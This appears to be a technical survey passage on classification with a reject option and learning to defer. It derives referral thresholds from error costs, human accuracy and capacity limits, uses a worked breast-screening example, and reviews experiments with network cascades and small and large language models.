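When the costs are unknown, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, set the two thresholds from two limits: the largest acceptable share of positive cases referred and the largest acceptable share of negative cases referred. Their procedure starts with the thresholds at the two ends of the ROC curve and moves them inward until both limits hold. On a data set with 335 positive and 3,842 negative cases, they compared it with a method of Pietraszek's that limits only the overall share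 of referrals. With equal error costs and a limit of 30%, Pietraszek's method referred 73% of the positive cases and recognised 26% of those it kept, while theirs referred 28% and recognised 83%. When a missed positive cost twice as much as a false alarm, Pietraszek's method referred 42% and recognised 73%, so much of the gap came from the equal costs. Higher recognition of positives also does not by itself mean a lower total cost.

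### One threshold on conditional risk

The conditional risk equals c = 0.3 at both ends of the interval. At p = 0.03 the answer "healthy" has expected loss 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, and at p = 0.7 the answer "disease" has expected loss 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The argument for Chow's rule compares r(x), the expected loss of the classifier's best answer, with c, and does not require equal error costs. Referring when r(x) > c therefore remains optimal for any table of losses and any number of labels, provided that r(x) is the conditional risk as Franc and colleagues define it.

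Suppose a classifier chooses among "healthy", "benign lump" and "cancer". A missed cancer costs 10, a false cancer alarm costs 1, and confusing the other two labels costs 0.2. For an image with probabilities 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, the best answer is "healthy", with an expected loss of 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.18. For a second image with probabilities 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, the best answer is also "healthy", but the expected loss is 0.804. If referral costs c = 0.3, the classifier should label the first image, where its confidence is 0.59, and refer the second, where its confidence is 0.90. Some systems also use a separate threshold for each label to correct errors in estimated probabilities, but the difference here comes only from the costs.

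Chow's relation between errors and referrals also holds with unequal error costs, if the cost of the classifier's errors replaces their number. For the screening images with M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.15, 25% of the images have a risk of 0.10 and the rest have a risk above 0.15. The integral of the referral rate over referral costs from 0 to 0.15 is therefore 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.1375 per image, which matches the total of 137.5 for 1,000 images.

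Instead of coming from a table, the loss can depend on the probability that a classifier reports for each label. One such loss is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rule for this loss as a function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probabilities are from the true ones. The conditional risk is this divergence plus the uncertainty in the label itself. In group C, where the true disease probability is 0.40, a classifier that reports 0.40 has a risk of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and one that reports 0.10 has a risk of 0.98. At c = 0.8, the first should keep the image and the second should refer it.

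In regression, the program predicts a number, such as the diameter of a tumour in millimetres. With squared loss, the expected loss of a prediction a is the variance of the true value given x, plus the squared distance between a and the mean of the true value given x. The best prediction is that mean, which leaves the *conditional variance* as the conditional risk, and the rule refers when this variance exceeds c. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* for a referral cost that may depend on x. At c = 9 mm², a referral costs as much as an error of 3 mm, and the rule refers every tumour whose diameter has a standard deviation above 3 mm given x, whether the predicted diameter is 5 mm or 50 mm. Variance has no general upper limit, so regression has no counterpart to the ceiling of 0.91.

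Cheng and colleagues avoid estimating the conditional variance, which is difficult. They train a second model to choose between "refer" and "keep", with the observed squared error as the weight for "refer" and c as the weight for "keep". On average the squared error of the best prediction equals the variance, so if the second model is well trained, it refers cases where the variance is above c. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, fix the share of referrals and also get a threshold on the variance. They estimate the mean and the variance from labelled cases, then set the threshold on a second set, which needs no labels because the share of referrals does not depend on the true values.

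### A human with fixed sensitivity and specificity

So far c has included the human's mistakes. Now let c cover only the review, and let the human find a share s of the sick, the *sensitivity*, and correctly clear a share u of the healthy, the *specificity*. These shares are the same for every image. A referral then has an expected loss of

c + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − u)F.

This is a referral that costs c + (1 − s)M for a sick woman and c + (1 − u)F for a healthy one. Putting these two costs into Hu's formula gives the new interval:

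(c + (1 − u)F)/(sM + (1 − u)F) < p < (uF − c)/(uF + (1 − s)M).

Medicine has long had the same two-threshold result for a doctor who can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated, or order an imperfect test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold, and the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between them. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas in terms of the benefit of treating a sick patient, the harm of treating a healthy one, and the cost and harm of the test, which correspond to M, F and c respectively.

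With M = 10, F = 1, c = 0.1, s = 0.9 and u = 0.8, the interval runs from 0.3/9.2 ≈ 0.033 to 0.7/1.8 ≈ 0.389. For a perfect human it would run from 0.01 to 0.9.

The upper end moves so far because the human misses some sick women. At that end, the choice is between answering "disease", which can only cause a false alarm, and referring, which can turn a correct "disease" into a miss. For a healthy woman, a referral lowers the expected cost by 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. For a sick woman, it raises the expected cost by 1.1, which is 0.1 for the review plus a one in ten chance of a miss that costs 10. These balance when p/(1 − p) = 0.7/1.1, at p ≈ 0.389. With a perfect human, a referral adds only 0.1 for a sick woman and saves 0.9 for a healthy one, so the upper end is 0.9. If the human made only false alarms (s = 1, u = 0.8), it would be 0.875. If she made only misses (s = 0.9, u = 1), it would be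 0.45. Her false alarms account for most of the change at the lower end.

An image with a disease probability of 0.5 is thus no longer worth referring. The radiologist would be right on 85% of such images and the answer "disease" is right on half, but "disease" has an expected loss of 0.5, while referral has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. A higher specificity hardly changes this. With the same costs, the radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 93.4% in the breast screening study by Leibig and colleagues would give a referral interval from 0.019 to 0.377.

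Böttcher and Felder show that the gain from a test is greatest at the probability where treating and not treating are equally good, here 1/11, and falls off in a straight line on either side. The height of the peak depends on s + u − 1, known as the Youden index. It follows that referral pays for some image only if

c < (s + u − 1) × MF/(M + F).

For this radiologist the limit is 0.7 × 0.91 ≈ 0.64. A human who calls a fixed share of women sick without looking has a Youden index of zero, so is not worth consulting even at a referral cost of zero.

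Suppose the radiologist has s = 0.9 and u = 0.8 on all four groups in the screening example. The rule then refers only group D. Group C, at 0.40, lies just above the upper end of the referral interval, so the classifier answers "disease" there. The total is 300, against 337.5 with no referral. Using the perfect human's interval of 0.01 to 0.9 would refer A, C and D and raise the total to 350.4, which is worse than no referral. Most of the increase over 300 comes from group A, where she would raise about 78 false alarms among 392 healthy women.

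A single threshold on conditional risk also fails here. The classifier's expected loss minus the human's equals c at both ends of the interval, but the human's expected loss differs between the ends, so the classifier's risk does too. It is about 0.33 at the lower end and 0.61 at the upper end. Two thresholds on p are enough to apply this comparison only if the human's accuracy depends on nothing about the image except its true label.

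## Human accuracy that varies from case to case

A radiologist's accuracy usually depends on more than whether the woman is sick. In the screening table she is right on 95% of the images in group D and 62% of those in group C, although most women in both groups are healthy. So let human accuracy be any function h(x), and let q(x) be the confidence. The cost c now covers only the review, because h(x) accounts for the human's mistakes. As before, every error costs 1, whoever makes it.

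### Comparing machine and human on one case

If the classifier decides, the expected loss is 1 − q(x). If the case goes to the human, it is 1 − h(x) + c. Referral is cheaper when

h(x) − q(x) > c.

The left-hand side is the *loss difference*, the classifier's expected loss on x minus the human's. It is the average number of errors prevented by referring such a case, so the rule refers a case when referral prevents enough errors to justify the review. The rule compares the confidence with h(x) − c, which varies from case to case, instead of the fixed threshold in Chow's rule.

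Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for c = 0, where the system refers a case to the human if its confidence is at most h(x). Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved it for any constant c. Their proof starts with a system that refers nothing and calculates how each referral changes the total expected loss. A referral replaces an expected loss of 1 − q(x) with 1 − h(x) + c, so it adds q(x) − h(x) + c to the total. The total is lowest if the system refers exactly those cases for which this sum is negative. A wrong decision on a case therefore raises the expected loss by |h(x) − q(x) − c|.

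The argument also works for other losses. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state that for any loss, the rule is to refer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least c. Wu and Sarwate (2024), in *Learning To Help*, consider an old device that can send a case to a server, and they let the server's errors have more or less weight than the device's. Suppose each of the radiologist's mistakes counts as three errors because nobody checks her work. At c = 0.06, referring a case from group D has a total expected loss of 3 × 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.21. The classifier's expected loss is 0.25, so referral is still better, but by 0.04 instead of 0.14.

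Jitkrittum and colleagues show that when several people could take a case, it should go to the person or classifier with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

### What the human knows and the classifier does not

When the classifier knows the exact posterior, referral can help only if the human has information beyond x. Suppose that a second reader sees only x, so her answer can depend on the truth only through x. Her chance of being right on an image is then an average of the two posterior probabilities, weighted by how often she answers "disease" and "healthy" on such images. This average cannot exceed the larger posterior, which is the confidence, so she would be right on at most 75% of group D. The radiologist in the table is right on 95% of group D, so she must be using something else, such as earlier mammograms or the woman's history. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*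 (2026) gives the same reason why an expert could outperform even the best possible classifier.

Real classifiers are less accurate than the true posterior would allow, so a human can do better from the same input. The rule still holds if q(x) is the true probability that the classifier's answer is right. The proof by Jitkrittum and colleagues applies at any level of classifier or human accuracy.

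Human accuracy at x already averages over what the human knows beyond x, so adding a bonus for that knowledge would count it twice. Suppose that half of the women in group C have an earlier mammogram on file, and that the radiologist is right on 70% of their images and 54% of the others. The rule uses only the average, the 62% in the table. Mozannar and Sontag give the expert a source of information separate from x, but it affects their rule only through the probability that she is right given x.

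The rule improves if the missing fact becomes part of x. Suppose the referral system learns which women have an earlier mammogram, and the classifier's confidence stays at 0.60 for both halves of group C. The loss difference is then 0.10 for the 100 images with an earlier mammogram and −0.06 for the other 100. At c = 0.06, referring the images with an earlier mammogram lowers the expected total loss by 100 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 4. If the system cannot tell the halves apart, no referral from group C lowers the expected loss.

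The comparison selects the better of two answers, but an answer that uses both sources of information can be better still. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the machine sees one feature of each case and the human sees another. Each is right half the time on every case, so every referral rule is too. A predictor that also receives the human's feature does better. In the screening example, the radiologist might enter what she knows from the woman's history and let the classifier update its probability. She would then be supplying information instead of a final answer. The rule h(x) − q(x) > c is optimal only among systems that choose between the machine's own answer and the human's.

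### When a confidence threshold is still optimal

If human accuracy is a constant a, the rule becomes

q(x) < a − c.

If the human is equally accurate on every case, Chow's rule still applies, with the human's error rate added to the review cost. For a radiologist who is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, the threshold at c = 0.06 is 1 − (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.84.

Researchers who pair a small language model with a large one often assume that the large model's expected loss does not vary with the small model's confidence. The small model answers first, and the system calls the large one if the small one's confidence is low. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) proves that a single threshold is optimal under this assumption if the small model is calibrated. The threshold depends on the large model's error rate and price, so an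 operator can replace the small model with another calibrated one and keep the threshold.

That proof applies to rules that use only the confidence. A rule that uses x can do better, even if the human's average accuracy is the same at every confidence level. Suppose 100 images all have a confidence of 0.75, and the human is right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, for an average of 80%. Referring an image then reduces the expected loss by 0.05 on average, which is less than c = 0.06, so a rule based on confidence keeps all 100. A rule that distinguishes the halves refers the 50 images on which the human is 95% accurate, which lowers the total expected loss, including c, by 50 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 7.

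*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption for classification by letting the large model's error rate depend on the label that the small model predicts, but on nothing else. The best thresholds then differ by label, and at each of them the small model's error rate exceeds the large model's by the same amount. For a calibrated small model, the threshold for a label is a − c, where a is the large model's accuracy on cases that the small model gives that label. Separate thresholds would not help with the four screening groups, because the problem is the order of groups C and D, which both get the label "healthy".

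A confidence threshold can be optimal even when human accuracy varies from case to case. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it is optimal at every referral rate if ranking cases from lowest to highest confidence also ranks them from largest to smallest loss difference. Cases may tie on loss difference, because the order of equally useful referrals does not matter.

Human accuracy can therefore rise with confidence, as one would expect if the cases that are easy for the machine tend to be easy for people. It only has to rise more slowly than confidence does. Suppose that h = 0.6 + 0.35q, so that the human is right on 77.5% of cases at a confidence of 0.5 and on 95% at a confidence of 1. At c = 0.05 the rule refers when

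0.6 + 0.35q − q > 0.05, which means q < 0.55/0.65 ≈ 0.846.

For any other review cost the threshold is (0.6 − c)/0.65. Raising c by 0.01 lowers the threshold by about 0.015, compared with 0.01 when human accuracy is constant. An error in c moves the threshold more when human accuracy rises more steeply with confidence. If human accuracy rose exactly as fast as confidence, the loss difference would be the same for every case, so the system should refer either every case or none.

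The referral order reverses where human accuracy falls faster than confidence. From group D to group C, confidence falls by 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.60, but the radiologist's accuracy falls by 0.33, from 0.95 to 0.62. Images in group C are therefore worse candidates for referral than those in group D, even though the classifier is less confident about them.

For one fixed review cost c, the condition is weaker still. A confidence threshold is optimal if the loss difference is above c for all cases with confidence below some value and at most c for all cases with confidence above it. The order of the loss differences on either side of that value does not matter. The ordering condition is equivalent to requiring this for every possible c.

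### The four groups

At a review cost of 0.06, the comparison for the 1,000 screening images is as follows.

| Group | Images | Confidence | Human accuracy | Loss difference | Cost if the classifier decides | Cost if the human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 8 | 36 |
| B | 250 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 25 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 80 | 88 |
| D | 150 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 37.5 | 16.5 |

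Only B and D have a loss difference above 0.06, so the best rule refers those two groups and keeps A and C. The total is 8 + 20 + 80 + 16.5 = 124.5.

No confidence threshold can refer B and D without also referring C, because C has the lowest confidence and goes to the human first. Referring C adds 200 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 8 to the total, bringing it to 132.5, the lowest any confidence threshold can achieve here. Referring only C and D gives a total of 137.5, and a designer who put the radiologist's average accuracy of 90% into the formula a − c would choose that rule.

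How much a confidence threshold loses depends on the review cost.

| Review cost c | Best rule refers | Total | Best confidence threshold refers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | B, C, D | 102.5 | B, C, D | 102.5 |
| 0.06 | B, D | 124.5 | B, C, D | 132.5 |
| 0.10 | D | 135.5 | none | 150.5 |
| 0.25 | none | 150.5 | none | 150.5 |

At c = 0.01, a confidence threshold is optimal even though it refers C before D, because B, C and D are all worth a review and A is not. It would also be optimal at c = 0.06 if the radiologist were right on more than 66% of group C. At c = 0.10, the best rule still saves 15 by referring group D, but a confidence threshold cannot refer D without also referring the 200 blurred images, which cancels the whole gain. An operator who tried only confidence thresholds would wrongly conclude that referral is useless.

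Each group in this example has its own confidence, so referring every image with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.95 would also reach 124.5. With real images, cases like those in C and D would share many confidence values, so no set of confidence bands could separate them.

### Experiments with a second model in place of the human

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested how much a confidence threshold loses in practice, using a second neural network in place of the human. A small network classifies pictures and refers some of them to the second network, which is usually larger. The mathematics is the same, and the researchers can get the second network's answer on every picture, which would be expensive with a radiologist. But both networks see the same picture, so a gain from referral can come only from the small network's shortcomings, not from information that only the second network has.

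In the main experiment, the small network (MobileNet V2) had learned all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The second network (EfficientNet B0) trained on every photograph in the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the rest. It was a generalist when it trained on all the other photographs and a dog specialist when it trained on only 4% or 2% of them.

The researchers first compared a confidence threshold with a rule that subtracts the small network's confidence from the second network's. This *relative confidence* needs the second network's output on every picture, so it saves no computation, but it indicates how much there is to gain. Relative confidence was hardly better than confidence alone when the second network was a generalist, but much better when the second network was a specialist. A confidence threshold sends the specialist every picture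 on which the small network has low confidence, including pictures without dogs, which the specialist classifies even less accurately than the small network does.

Relative confidence can also fail when a network is given inputs unlike its training data. A network trained only on pictures of dogs was often highly confident about pictures without dogs. In such cases its confidence is a poor substitute for h(x), and the rule can send the network the wrong pictures.

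A practical rule has to predict the loss difference without running the second network. The researchers trained a very small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, to predict the difference using only the first network's ten highest probabilities, its predicted label and the entropy of its output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. They tried three training targets.

| Name | What the small predictor estimates | Refer when |
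|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | whether the second network is right minus whether the first is (1, 0 or −1) | the estimate exceeds c |
| Diff-Prob | the probability that the second network gives the true label minus the probability that the first gives it | the estimate exceeds c |
| MaxProb | the second network's confidence | the estimate minus the first network's confidence exceeds c |

For a given x, the average of the Diff-01 target is h(x) − q(x). A predictor that minimizes squared error on enough data therefore approaches this difference, which is the quantity in the optimal rule. The researchers trained these predictors on 10,000 held-out photographs for ImageNet and 5,000 for the smaller data set described below. They compared the predictors with a confidence threshold, an entropy threshold, and random referral.

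With the dog specialist, the learned rules were more accurate than a confidence threshold, especially at low referral rates. The predictor can use the small network's predicted label to determine whether the network classified the image as a dog, while a confidence threshold ignores that information. With the generalist, the confidence threshold was highly competitive with the learned rules.

In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training pictures from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and trained both networks on the result. Neither network can do better than guess on pictures with random labels, so referring them gains nothing, much as with the blurred images in group C. A confidence threshold refers them anyway. The learned rules were more accurate over a large range of referral rates because they did not refer pictures for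 which the first network's confidence was extremely low. Diff-01 again clearly beat the confidence threshold on Mini-ImageNet, a data set where 60% of the labels were wrong. The advantage also held for a chain of three networks on CIFAR-100 with random labels in 25 classes.

In the other experiment, each common class had 500 training pictures and each rare class had 50, while the test set contained all classes equally often. The larger network did better on the rare classes. When 50 or 25 of the 100 classes were common, the learned rules, especially Diff-01, beat the confidence threshold by sending pictures from rare classes to the larger network. When all 100 classes were equally common, the learned rules had little or no advantage.

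The gains also vanished when the second network was almost always right, which is the case of constant human accuracy. The researchers paired a network that had only two hidden units with a much larger one on handwritten digits, and the confidence threshold was competitive. They give two other reasons why a learned rule may not help. If the second network's probabilities are the true posteriors, predicting its confidence from x is the same task that the first network already performs, and a small predictor is unlikely to do it better. If nothing in the first network's output predicts where the second one errs, the best available estimate of the second network's accuracy is a constant, which again gives a confidence threshold.

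A learned rule can also be worse. When the second network trained on all the dogs and 8% of the other pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and Diff-01 overfitted despite its size, doing well on its training pictures but failing on new ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that using an estimated loss difference instead of the true one raises the expected loss by at most twice the estimate's root-mean-square error, so the bound gives no useful guarantee when the estimate is poor on new cases.

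### Tests since then

In 2026, Soen and colleagues ran a variant of these experiments on CIFAR-100 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST (tissue images) and DermaMNIST (skin lesion images), repeating each setting 11 times. The methods performed similarly on clean data. On clean CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 70.2% with a confidence threshold that referred half of the images and 67.3% with random referral.

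The methods' results differed when the second network was a specialist. On DermaMNIST, where the second network had seen all the training images of melanoma and moles but only a fifth of the others, the confidence threshold did extremely badly. Diff-01 was among the best methods there, though its results varied a lot between runs. On PathMNIST, with a specialist in three tissue types associated with tumors, Diff-01 failed, which Soen and colleagues think may come from overfitting. Their alternative training target, based on the kinds of cases each network does well on, came first or second on most of the corrupted data. These results suggest that neither a confidence threshold nor a simple learned rule is a safe default when the second decider is strong on some cases and weak on others.

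Plain thresholds often do well with language models, where the larger model tends to be a generalist. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) applied a threshold to scoring educational assessments, pairing a small and a large model from the same family. The Claude pair cost 76% less than using the large model for everything, at the cheapest threshold that kept a chance-corrected measure of agreement within 0.02 of the large model's. Charalampakos and colleagues saved about 82% of the computation on a sentiment task without losing accuracy, using models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The second decider's accuracy still matters, though. On their translation task, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the best policy was to refer almost nothing, however unsure the smaller model was.

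The result can also change with the type of case. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a chain of three models to detect several types of false statements in generated text, with each model passing on the items it was least confident about. For three types, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of the items. For another type, every referral rate tested lowered accuracy.

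*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison. The task is to read an article about a randomized trial and decide whether an outcome increased, decreased or did not change significantly. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions. Gemma 4 31B, a general model released in 2026 with about eight times as many parameters and no training for the task, was right on 87.5%. Li also measured the combined accuracy when the large model answered the questions on which the small model was least confident. The reported accuracies imply these changes in the number of right answers.

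| Questions, ordered by the small model's confidence | Number | Change if the large model answers |
|---|---|---|
| least confident 10% | 121 | +8 |
| next 10% | 122 | −20 |
| next 10% | 122 | −25 |
| next 20% | 244 | −24 |
| most confident 50% | 609 | −2 |

The large model's accuracy varied widely, from about 69% on the fifth of questions where the small model was least confident to about 92% on the rest. Questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other.

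The loss difference is positive for the least confident tenth, strongly negative for the next two tenths, and close to zero for the confident half. With free referrals, it crosses zero once in this table, near the 10% mark, so a confidence threshold is a reasonable rule at that referral rate. The gain there is only eight questions, and Li does not claim that it is real. At higher rates the ordering condition fails. With half of the questions referred, the confidence threshold got 87.7% right, while random referral would get 90.1%, because the threshold refers the questions on which the large model does worst, while random referral includes many easy ones that both models answer correctly.

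Li also trained a referral rule on a separate set of questions and found no detectable difference between it and the confidence threshold at any of the four referral rates. The rule had little to learn, because the large model was right and the small one wrong on only 37 of the 1,218 questions, while the opposite was true on 100. A referral rule would have had to identify all 37 to reach the maximum accuracy of 95.7%. The model Li released does not refer any questions.

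## Referral under a limit on human time

At a review cost of 0.06, the best rule sends 400 of the 1,000 screening images to the radiologist. If she has time for only 150, she needs a way to choose among them. A hospital may also know how many images its staff can read in a week but not the cost of one reading in units of errors. Both situations call for a referral limit instead of a referral cost. For now, we assume that readings within the limit have no cost.

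### A limit when the human is equally good on every case

Suppose the radiologist is right on 85% of images of every kind and can read 300 of them. She makes 45 errors whichever 300 she reads, so the choice affects only the classifier's errors on the other 700. Those are fewest if she reads the images with the highest conditional risk, which are all 200 in group C (risk 0.40) and 100 of the 150 in group D (risk 0.25). The classifier then makes 8 + 25 + 12.5 = 45.5 errors on the rest, bringing the total to 90.5.

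The limit therefore sets the threshold. The classifier refers images in order of conditional risk, highest first, until the places run out, and the threshold is the risk of the last image referred. Franc and colleagues give a formula that also covers ties, where several images have the same risk. In the example, the classifier must keep at least 70% of the images. Images with a risk below 0.25 make up 65% and those with a risk of at most 0.25 make up 80%, so the threshold is 0.25. The classifier keeps an image exactly at the threshold with probability (0.70 − 0.65)/0.15 = 1/3, so it keeps a random 50 images from group D. If risks vary smoothly from case to case, almost no case lies exactly at the threshold and the random choice is unnecessary.

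A designer can also assign a fixed loss to each referral, as Chow did, or set a target error rate for the cases the classifier keeps and then keep as many as the target allows. Pietraszek introduced the versions with a referral limit and with an error target for two labels. Franc and colleagues solve them for any number of labels and any table of losses, and prove that all three problems lead to a threshold on conditional risk, with only the way to find the threshold differing. The system refers cases above the threshold, keeps those below it, and may choose at random among those exactly at it.

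| What the designer fixes | A value that leads to a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Cost of one referral | 0.25 |
| Largest share of cases referred | 30% |
| Largest error rate on the cases the classifier keeps | 6.5% |

The threshold of 0.25 is far above the target of 6.5% because low-risk images offset higher-risk ones in the average. Each of the 400 images in group A has a risk 0.045 below the target, so together they have 400 × 0.045 = 18 fewer expected errors than the target allows. Accepting group B offsets 250 × 0.035 = 8.75 of these. The remaining 9.25 are enough to accept 50 images from group D, each of which has a risk 0.185 above the target. An operator who used 6.5% as the threshold would refer groups B, C and D, which is 600 images instead of 300.

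A limit also requires less of the classifier than a cost or a target does, because only the ranking of cases by risk matters. If the classifier reported half the true risk on every image, a limit of 30% would still send the same groups to the radiologist, but a referral cost of 0.25 would send her nothing, because the highest reported risk would be 0.20. Franc and colleagues use the term "proper uncertainty score" for any number that ranks inputs by their conditional risk.

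Their three problems leave out the human's errors, which matter when the limit is high. With 500 places, minimizing the error rate on the images the classifier keeps requires referring 150 images from group B. The classifier errs on 10% of those images and this radiologist on 15%, so referring them adds 7.5 errors. When her errors count, a case should go to her only if its risk is also above her error rate, even if some places stay empty.

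### The price of a place

In the original table, the radiologist's accuracy ranges from 62% to 98%, so the number of errors she makes depends on which images she reads. If she can read 150 images and takes those with the lowest confidence, all of them come from group C. She prevents 0.02 errors per image there, or 3 in total, which leaves 147.5 of the 150.5 errors. If she reads 150 images from group D instead, she prevents 0.20 per image, or 30 in total, and 120.5 errors remain.

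Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for any fixed classifier, the best rule under a referral limit is a threshold on the loss difference. The loss difference, Δ(x), is the average number of errors that referring case x prevents. If at most a share b of cases may go to the human, the system should refer the set of cases with the largest total Δ within that limit.

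The proof replaces the limit with a price, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the system pays τ errors for every referral and receives a credit of τb per case, enough to pay for the places it may use. At this price it should refer every case with Δ(x) > τ. The result, averaged over all cases, is

G(τ) = τb + E[max(Δ(x) − τ, 0)],

where E stands for the average.

For any τ ≥ 0, no rule that respects the limit can prevent more than G(τ) errors per case. Subtracting τ for each referral takes at most τb per case from the errors such a rule prevents, and what remains cannot exceed the second term of G(τ). Each τ therefore gives an upper bound on what referral can achieve, and the theorem's threshold t is the τ at which this bound is lowest. A rule that refers every case with Δ(x) > t and none with Δ(x) < t, and that fills all the places, reaches this lowest bound exactly,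 so it is optimal.

The formula for t gives the value of τ at which the places run out. A small increase in τ raises the credit in proportion to b and lowers the second term in proportion to the share of cases with Δ(x) above τ. G therefore falls while that share exceeds the limit b and rises once it is below b. For 200 places among the 1,000 images, the values are as follows.

| Price τ | Credit for 200 places | Errors prevented, after paying for referrals | Bound on errors prevented |
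|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| 0.08 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The bound is lowest at t = 0.08, where it is 34 errors. The radiologist reaches it by reading all of group D and a random fifth of group B, which prevents 30 + 4 = 34 errors and leaves 116.5. If she instead read the 200 images with the lowest confidence, they would all come from group C, and she would prevent 4 errors and leave 146.5.

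The value of t also equals the number of errors that one more place would prevent. The next table gives the results for other limits, assuming that referrals by confidence fill every place and referrals by loss difference stop when another would not help.

| Places | Errors left, lowest confidence first | Errors left, largest loss difference first | Errors prevented by one more place |
|---|---|---|---|
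| 150 | 147.5 | 120.5 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 146.5 | 116.5 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 112.5 | 100.5 | 0.02 |
| 600 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| 800 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 0 |

A hospital that puts the cost of an error at 500 euros should pay up to 40 euros for an additional reading if it has 200 places, and up to 10 euros if it has 400. Above 600 places, the limit no longer binds and t is zero. The best rule then refers the 600 images with a positive loss difference and leaves any remaining places empty. A system that filled 800 places would send 200 images from group A to the radiologist, who is less accurate on them than the classifier.

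If each review also has a cost c, the system refers a case when Δ(x) > c + t. With c = 0.06 and 200 places, t is 0.02 and the threshold is again 0.08. With 500 places, only the 400 images in groups B and D are worth reviewing, so t is zero and the threshold is 0.06. A limit on human time can raise the threshold above the review cost but never lower it.

The theorem limits the average share of referrals, but a working radiologist can read only so many images each day. If each day brings 1,000 images at random, the number from group D has a standard deviation of about 11, so a fixed threshold that refers group D would send her more than 150 images on about half the days. When the whole batch is available in the morning, the system can rank it and refer exactly the top 150. When cases arrive one at a time and wait in a queue, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the benefit needed to justify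 a referral depends on how busy the human is.

The human's expected loss in Δ(x) must be calculated by averaging the experts' individual losses rather than by taking the loss of their average answer. Suppose a tumour measures 20 mm, and half of the radiologists would say 17 mm and half 23 mm. Their average answer is correct, but the case goes to one radiologist, whose squared error is 9 mm² either way. Okati and colleagues prove that replacing the experts' answers with their average understates the expected loss from referral whenever the experts disagree.

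They tested their method on 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five people as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 photographs of galaxies with more than 30 labels each. They simulated a referral by drawing one of the recorded labels at random. Their method gave the lowest error of all the methods and limits they tried, at a limit of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Its competitors included rules that rank cases by confidence alone, but the comparison does not isolate the value of the ranking, because their method also trains the classifier to suit the referral rule. They counted the most common label as the truth, which favours the human. Each galaxy had only two possible labels, so a randomly drawn person was right at least half the time. Even so, with no limit, their rule left some of the galaxies to the classifier, whereas it sent almost all the tweets to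 people.

### Ties at the threshold

Okati and colleagues state their rule with a strict inequality, so a case goes to the human only if its loss difference is greater than t. In the screening example with 200 places, t is 0.08. Only group D is above it, and group B, which is exactly at 0.08, stays with the classifier. The radiologist reads 150 images, 50 places stay empty, and 120.5 errors remain instead of 116.5. With 350 places, t is still 0.08, so the rule still refers only group D. Adding all of group C would fit within that limit and leave 116.5 errors, while adding 200 images from group B instead would leave 104.5.

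With exactly 150 places, G is the same at every price from 0.08 to 0.20. The strict rule refers group D at all of these prices except 0.20, where it refers nobody. The deterministic form of the theorem therefore assumes that no noticeable share of cases has a loss difference exactly equal to t.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, give an extreme case. The human knows every label, while x carries no information, so the classifier is right half the time on every input. At most 20% of cases can go to the human. The loss difference is 0.5 everywhere and the best penalty per referral is also 0.5, so a rule that refers only when the difference exceeds the penalty refers nothing, and the system errs on 50% of cases. Sending any fifth of the cases to the human would reduce the error to 40%. Charusaie and Samadi count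 Okati and colleagues among the researchers who use the penalty method without checking that the best rule at the chosen penalty is unique.

The fix is the same as in Franc and colleagues' problem. The system refers every case above t and a random fraction of those at t, equal to the number of places left divided by the number of tied cases. For 200 places this is 50/250, or one fifth. Picking the 50 images from group B in another way, such as by file number, works equally well if the method is unrelated to how hard the images are. Ties are rare when a neural network estimates the loss difference, but common when the score takes only a few values, as with a checklist that gives each patient between 0 and 5 points.

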